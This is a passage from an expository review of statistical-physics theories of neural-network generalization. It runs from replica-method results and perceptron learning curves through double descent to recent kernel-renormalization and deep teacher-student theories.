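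Their theory also mainly covers finite classes. With continuous weights, the sum over students is infinite, and they could only suggest replacing the class with a finite set of representatives. They add that they knew of no natural infinite class whose learning curve was not a power law, so VC theory may be good enough for most such classes.

The sudden jump is also fragile. When the student cannot reproduce the rule because a minimum number of its weights must be wrong, the jump in their bound disappears once the lowest achievable error exceeds about 1.2%. With Gaussian noise on the inputs, the threshold is about 2.0%. These thresholds apply to the jump in the bound and not necessarily to the true one, but they suggest that even a few percent of unavoidable errors in the data could hide the effect.

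A separate objection is that the replica method exchanges two limits without justification, which is why Haussler and colleagues avoided it. The method's record since then has been good. Zecchina and Perrupato recount that mathematicians eventually confirmed Giorgio Parisi's replica solution of the standard spin-glass model. Mézard and Parisi also applied replicas to the random assignment problem, which is to pair up two equal groups at the lowest total cost when every possible pair has a random cost. They predicted a total of π²/6 for large groups, and David Aldous proved it in 2001.

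Mathematicians have proved Gardner's capacity formula for perceptrons with continuous weights, where the problem is convex. The problem is not convex when weights are restricted to ±1, and this case has been harder, but Michel Talagrand verified the replica formula for its free energy at sufficiently high temperature. Both results apply to random labels rather than labels generated by a teacher.

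Herschkowitz and Opper (2001), in *Retarded Learning*, studied a problem closer to learning curves, in which a network has to find a hidden direction in unlabeled data. They proved that below a critical number of examples per dimension, even the best possible method does essentially no better than assuming there is no direction to find. Their lower bound on this number agrees with the replica prediction. In one of their cases, where the data vary half as much along the hidden direction as along any other, this bound is four examples per dimension. Each of these results needed its own proof, and none validates the replica method in general, but they make it hard to maintain the old complaint that its formulas are guesswork.

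### A classification of learning curves

The 1.448 calculation suggests that the shape of a learning curve generally depends on how the entropy behaves close to zero error. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992) proposed a classification of the possible asymptotic forms for realizable rules, which Haussler and colleagues later generalized. The main cases for realizable rules are as follows.

| Entropy s(ε) close to zero error | Learning curve |
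|---|---|
| Falls without limit, as ln ε | Error falls as 1/α |
| Vanishes as εʸ, with y between 0 and 1 | Error falls as a power of 1/α, with exponent 1/(1−y) |
| Vanishes as ε ln(1/ε) | Error falls exponentially |
| Vanishes as ε | Error reaches zero continuously at a finite load |
| Vanishes faster than ε | Error jumps to zero |

The continuous perceptron belongs in the first row and the Ising perceptron in the last. This is because the Ising perceptron's error ε is proportional to √δ and its entropy to δ ln(1/δ), so the entropy is of order ε² ln(1/ε).

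Discrete weights alone do not guarantee a sudden drop to zero error. Seung and colleagues also studied a perceptron with ±1 weights that outputs the weighted sum itself instead of its sign. If the error is half the mean squared difference between the student's and teacher's outputs, each scaled to have variance one, then ε = 1 − R. One wrong weight adds only 2/N to the error, so students with a few wrong weights are no longer easy to eliminate. Minimizing aε − s at high temperature gives R = tanh(a), so the error decays as 2e^(−2a) at large a and never reaches zero at a finite load. At low temperature this network does have a sudden transition from poor to good generalization, but the error stays above zero and then decays exponentially.

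*Four Types of Learning Curves* (Amari, Fujita and Shinomoto, 1992) also relied on the annealed approximation but classified learning curves differently, into four power laws, none of which has a sudden jump. With noiseless labels, the error falls as 1/P if only one setting of the parameters is correct, and as 1/P² if the correct settings fill a finite volume. With noisy labels, it falls as 1/√P for a deterministic machine, while for a stochastic one it approaches a constant as 1/P.

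For unrealizable rules, Haussler and colleagues found that their bound depends on how often a nearly optimal student disagrees with the best one, as well as on the entropy. Of two students with the same error, the one that disagrees with the best student less often is easier to eliminate, because only examples on which it and the best student disagree can let it match the best student's training score by luck. For the Ising perceptron with noisy inputs, a bound that ignores both disagreement and entropy falls toward the lowest achievable error as 1/√α. Including both improves the rate to ((ln α)/α)².

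## From single-layer networks to overparameterized deep networks

Deep networks for recognizing images often have far more weights than training examples. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, give the example of VGG, which has 155 million weights and was trained on 1.2 million photographs. Such a network is *overparameterized*, meaning that it has more weights than it needs to fit its training examples. VGG does well on new photographs, although the rule that the number of examples must grow with the number of weights suggests an error close to chance. VC bounds are also uninformative for a network with so many weights.

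### Networks that can fit noise

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) sharpened the puzzle in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, gave every training image a random label, and trained standard deep networks without changing any settings. The networks fit the random labels perfectly but were wrong on 90% of new images, the same as guessing. Networks trained in the same way on the true labels also fit their training set, but they generalized well.

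In classical theory, a low training error is good evidence of a low error on new inputs only if the class of networks is too simple to fit arbitrary labels. One possible explanation for why networks that can fit such labels still generalize is that training in effect uses only a simple part of the class, as Vapnik had conjectured about backpropagation. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) rejects this explanation, because a simple class would have left a high training error on the random labels. It also cites Zhang and colleagues' finding that networks can generalize without regularization, meaning penalties and other devices that discourage complicated fits. The argument doesn't rule out that the part of the class that training reaches depends on the labels. Advani and Saxe favor a view of this kind, in which networks that start from small weights learn simple functions first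 and so generalize if the labels follow a consistent rule.

The perceptron shows the same contrast on a small scale. Gardner showed that a perceptron with continuous weights can fit random labels for up to two examples per weight. With the same number of examples labeled by a teacher, the replica formula predicts an error of about 24% for a typical student that fits them all. The 1990s theory therefore already implied that a network able to fit random labels can still generalize. But the theory doesn't explain VGG's generalization, because the same formula predicts an error of about 49.8%, close to chance, for a perceptron with VGG's 130 weights per example.

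### Load and temperature as control knobs

Martin and Mahoney argued in 2017 that the older physics could still explain the experiment. They treat a deep network as a black box with two control parameters. One is an effective load, the amount of useful data relative to the network's complexity. Randomizing labels lowers this load. The other is an effective temperature, which is higher when training stops early.

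In Martin and Mahoney's picture, combinations of load and temperature fall into regions called phases. Generalization varies smoothly within a phase and changes sharply at a boundary. Randomizing some labels lowers the load, which can push a network out of a phase with good generalization. The network then still fits its training set but does badly on new inputs. Running fewer training steps raises the temperature and can bring it back. This would explain why, in their reading of the experiments, early stopping was the only common form of regularization that helped much. It also fits the 1992 result that some randomness in training can lower the error when the student can't reproduce the rule.

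Martin and Mahoney acknowledge that their account is qualitative and leave a quantitative version to later work. They don't calculate the effective load of any real network or the position of any boundary, so many different experimental results could fit their account. They also say their paper is the first to identify label noise with load and early stopping with temperature. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby had calculated how load and temperature affect particular simple networks, and Martin and Mahoney applied these ideas to deep learning 25 years later.

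### The error peak in linear networks

Advani and Saxe solved a simple case exactly, and Sompolinsky joined them as an author of the 2020 journal version. Their student is a single-layer network that outputs a weighted sum of its N inputs. A teacher of the same kind labels P random inputs, with Gaussian noise added to each label. The student learns by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the squared training error fastest.

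Even if the inputs come from a distribution with no preferred direction, any finite sample of them varies more along some directions than others. The eigenvalue λ of a direction measures this variation. Gradient descent learns each direction separately, at a speed proportional to λ, and λ also determines what the student finally learns:

- If λ is large, the examples determine the weight along that direction well.
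- If λ is small but not zero, only a large weight can account for noise in the labels, so the noise produces an error proportional to 1/λ.
- If λ is zero, the examples contain no information about that direction. The weight there stays frozen at its initial value, and the student neither learns the rule nor picks up noise.

The size of the amplified noise then depends on how many small eigenvalues there are. With two examples per weight, the eigenvalues of a large network lie between about 0.17 and 5.8. With half an example per weight, half are exactly zero and the rest lie between about 0.09 and 2.9. When the number of examples equals the number of weights, the eigenvalues extend down to zero, and the amplified noise has no upper limit.

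Suppose the teacher's noiseless output has variance 1, the label noise has variance 0.2, and the student starts with all weights at zero and trains for a very long time. Averaging over the eigenvalues gives these squared errors:

| Examples per weight | From unlearned directions | From amplified noise | Total, including 0.2 for noise in the new label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 1.12 |
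| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 1.80 | 2.10 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.20 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

A student that always answers zero has an error of 1.2, so training to the end near the peak is worse than not training at all. Stopping early helps because the student learns slowest along the directions with small eigenvalues, which add the most error.

The calculation explains why adding weights beyond the peak can reduce the error, but it doesn't show that very large networks are best. At 0.1 examples per weight the student has learned almost nothing, because in this model a larger student also has a larger teacher to learn. Advani and Saxe's evidence for large networks comes from simulations of nonlinear students. In these simulations, the error with the best stopping time kept falling as the student grew, even when the student was much larger than the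 teacher and had more hidden neurons (those between input and output) than examples. They partly explain this for a two-layer network whose first layer is random and fixed. Once there are more hidden neurons than examples, each further neuron adds a frozen direction, and the nonzero eigenvalues move away from zero.

This peak is now usually called *double descent*, because the error falls, rises and falls again as the network grows. It was known long before deep learning. Advani and Saxe credit LeCun, Kanter and Solla (1991) and the 1992 paper by Sompolinsky's group with earlier results on the error of a fully trained linear student, and they add an analysis of how learning proceeds over time. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, also trace the essential structure of double descent to the older physics of perceptrons.

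### Integrating out a deep linear network

In *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2020; published in *Physical Review X* in 2021), Li and Sompolinsky write that the classical results of earlier work on the statistical mechanics of learning were "formulated largely in the context of single-layer or shallow architectures". They add that the learning curves from that work showed generalization improving when there were many examples relative to the size of the system, and that deep learning challenges such intuitions.

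Li and Sompolinsky's own theory covers networks with L hidden layers of N neurons each, in which every neuron outputs a weighted sum of its inputs. Such a network can compute only what a single layer could, but training it is still a nonlinear problem because the output depends on products of weights from different layers. They use a Gibbs distribution with a penalty on large weights, and mostly consider zero temperature. Among the weight settings that fit the training set exactly, those with smaller weights are then more probable.

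To find the average behavior, they sum over all possible weights, one layer at a time:

1. They begin with the output weights. If the hidden weights are held fixed, this sum is a standard Gaussian integral. Its result depends on the hidden layers only through the *kernel*, a table of how similarly the top hidden layer responds to each pair of training inputs.
2. They then sum over the weights of the top hidden layer. The result has the same form as before, with the kernel of the layer below multiplied by a single number.
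3. They repeat this down to the input, which leaves the kernel of the raw inputs and one number, u.

In a large network, u satisfies

1 − u/σ² = α(1 − r/u^L).

Here σ² is the variance each weight would have without training data, and α = P/N is the number of examples per neuron in a hidden layer. The quantity r measures how hard the labels are to fit. It is the squared length of the shortest weight vector that would let a single-layer network fit them all, divided by Pσ². If the layers are infinitely wide, α is zero and u = σ². When α is very large, u^L approaches r. A finite width therefore gives a compromise between the size the weights would have without training data and the size needed to fit the labels.

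For example, with one hidden layer, σ = 1, α = 0.5 and r = 4, the equation becomes u² − 0.5u − 2 = 0, so u is about 1.69, compared with 1 at infinite width. At this α, a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons means 500 examples. An exact fit to arbitrary labels requires at least as many input components as examples, so the network has at least 500,000 weights, or 1,000 per example.

At zero temperature, the average prediction over the Gibbs distribution doesn't depend on u, and equals the prediction of a single-layer network at every width and depth. The variance of the predictions is u^L times that of a single-layer network. The expected squared error on a new input is the squared error of the average prediction plus this variance, so the hidden layers affect only the variance. In the example, the variance is 69% higher than at infinite width, so a wider network would do better. If r is 0.25 instead,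 the variance is 32% lower than at infinite width, and a wider network would do worse.

Depth matters too. For σ = 1 and α = 0.5, the variance is multiplied by these factors:

| Hidden layers | r = 4 | r = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.69 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 2.10 | 0.54 |
| Very many | 4 | 0.25 |

At σ = 1, adding width improves generalization when adding depth worsens it, and vice versa. With a smaller σ, both can improve it at once. Li and Sompolinsky conclude that making a network more complex can substantially improve its generalization even though the training error stays at zero.

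This is consistent with the 1992 argument that the number of examples should grow with the number of *independently* adjustable weights. A linear network's output depends on only one effective weight per input component, however many layers it has, and the theory assumes that P grows in proportion to the number of input components. The extra weights change how probable each function is without adding new functions. This explains why extra layers need not hurt, but not why deep networks outperform shallow ones, since the average prediction is still that of a single-layer network.

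The 1990s work averaged over random training sets. Li and Sompolinsky's formulas instead take the actual inputs and labels, so the theory applies to real images as well as structureless inputs.

### Adding nonlinear neurons

Practical networks use nonlinear neurons such as the *ReLU*, which outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and zero otherwise. Li and Sompolinsky extended their equation to these networks by an educated guess, substituting the kernel of an infinitely wide ReLU network for the linear one. In simulations with one hidden layer, on artificial data and on handwritten zeros and ones, the errors agreed closely with the prediction, even with about ten examples per hidden neuron. Agreement was reasonable up to about five hidden layers and failed beyond that. It also failed when the network was barely large enough to fit its training set, where the simulated error had a peak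 that the equation did not predict.

Baglioni, Keup and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, object that this extension lacked a principled argument for more than one hidden layer. They instead explicitly assume that the random variation of each layer's kernel follows the same statistical law in a nonlinear network as in a linear one. The theory then needs at most one number per layer. They tested it on standard image collections, using up to about ten layers and 1,000 examples, and found very good agreement with simulations overall, with discrepancies when the network was deep and the training set large. With more than about five layers, the simulated networks could also get stuck in metastable states.

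In the simplest version of this theory, for fully connected networks with one output, the kernel can change only in scale. Rescaling it doesn't change the average prediction at zero temperature, so any benefit of finite width has to come from lower variance. That conclusion follows partly from what the theory assumes. In convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at many positions in an image, the kernel can also change shape.

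The hidden neurons in these theories change only slightly during training. In *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks* (2024; published in *Nature Communications* in 2025), van Meegen and Sompolinsky study networks whose hidden neurons have to change more. They divide the output by N instead of √N, so the network can produce outputs of normal size only if its hidden neurons align with the task. They also strengthen the penalty on output weights as the training set grows, because large output weights would let the network produce such outputs without that alignment.

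The hidden neurons then organize differently depending on their type. In linear networks, every neuron responds to every class, with varying strength. In networks of sigmoidal neurons, whose output rises smoothly from zero to one, large groups of neurons share the same pattern of preferred classes. In ReLU networks, a few very active neurons represent the classes and the rest carry little information about the task.

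These changes have only a modest effect on generalization. On three classes of handwritten digits, with 100 examples and 100 hidden neurons, the networks did better than the infinite-width theory predicts, but mainly because their predictions varied less. In the linear case, the average prediction was exactly what random, untrained hidden neurons would give. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky call this an important limitation and suggest that good performance may require deeper nonlinear networks or more structure. A network with two hidden layers of 1,000 sigmoidal neurons, trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, reached only 45% accuracy.

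Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical physics of deep learning*, argue that the number of examples, P, limits these theories. If P grows only in proportion to the width, it is far smaller than the number of weights, so in a teacher–student setting the student's hidden weights have zero overlap with the teacher's, however well the student predicts. Barbier and colleagues instead let P grow in proportion to the number of weights, and calculate the lowest error that any student could achieve when the teacher is a nonlinear network of the same design.

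With enough data, the student's hidden neurons begin to match particular neurons of the teacher. The transitions to matching start in the layers closest to the input and move deeper, and deeper teachers are harder to learn. This result is closer to the 1992 work than the other recent theories are, since it again involves a matched teacher and student, a number of examples proportional to the number of weights, and sudden changes in overlap. In one comparison, the best achievable error with trained hidden layers was lower than the error of a network with random, fixed hidden neurons and about three times as many trainable weights.

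Barbier and colleagues add that large language models are closer to this setting than to extreme overparameterization, because training uses computing power most efficiently when the number of weights and the amount of training data grow in equal proportion. If so, the puzzle about VGG does not apply directly to language models. However, their theory doesn't cover language models, since it assumes random inputs and a teacher with random weights.

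### Does ordinary training reach a Gibbs distribution?

The theories of Li, van Meegen, Baglioni and their coauthors describe networks drawn from a Gibbs distribution. Most practical networks learn by stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the best direction for each step from a small random batch of examples. Huang and Deng explain that this training would also settle into a Gibbs distribution if the noise from the batches were equally strong in every direction and for every setting of the weights. The temperature would be proportional to the step size divided by the batch size. Real batch noise tends to be stronger in directions where the error curves steeply, and it changes as the weights change. The weights can then keep circulating after the training error has leveled off, which doesn't happen in equilibrium.

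Baglioni and colleagues reply that, according to earlier research, the choice of algorithm changes performance quantitatively but not qualitatively compared with the Gibbs distribution. Li and Sompolinsky offer some support for this, having found that gradient descent with early stopping follows similar trends, with the variance of the initial weights in the role of σ². A wider network did worse when the initial weights were large and better when they were small, as in the Gibbs theory. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky also report that sparse and shared codes appear in networks trained without noise.

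This is reasonable evidence for the trends, but weaker evidence for the numbers. Baglioni and colleagues report close agreement with simulations designed to sample the Gibbs distribution, which tests their approximations but not whether ordinary training gives the same errors. Barbier and colleagues found that the optimum can be hard to reach. In the comparison with random hidden neurons, they obtained the best error by starting the simulation close to the teacher's weights. Practical algorithms that start without this knowledge can get stuck at worse solutions that the theory also predicts, depending in particular on whether the teacher's output weights are discrete.
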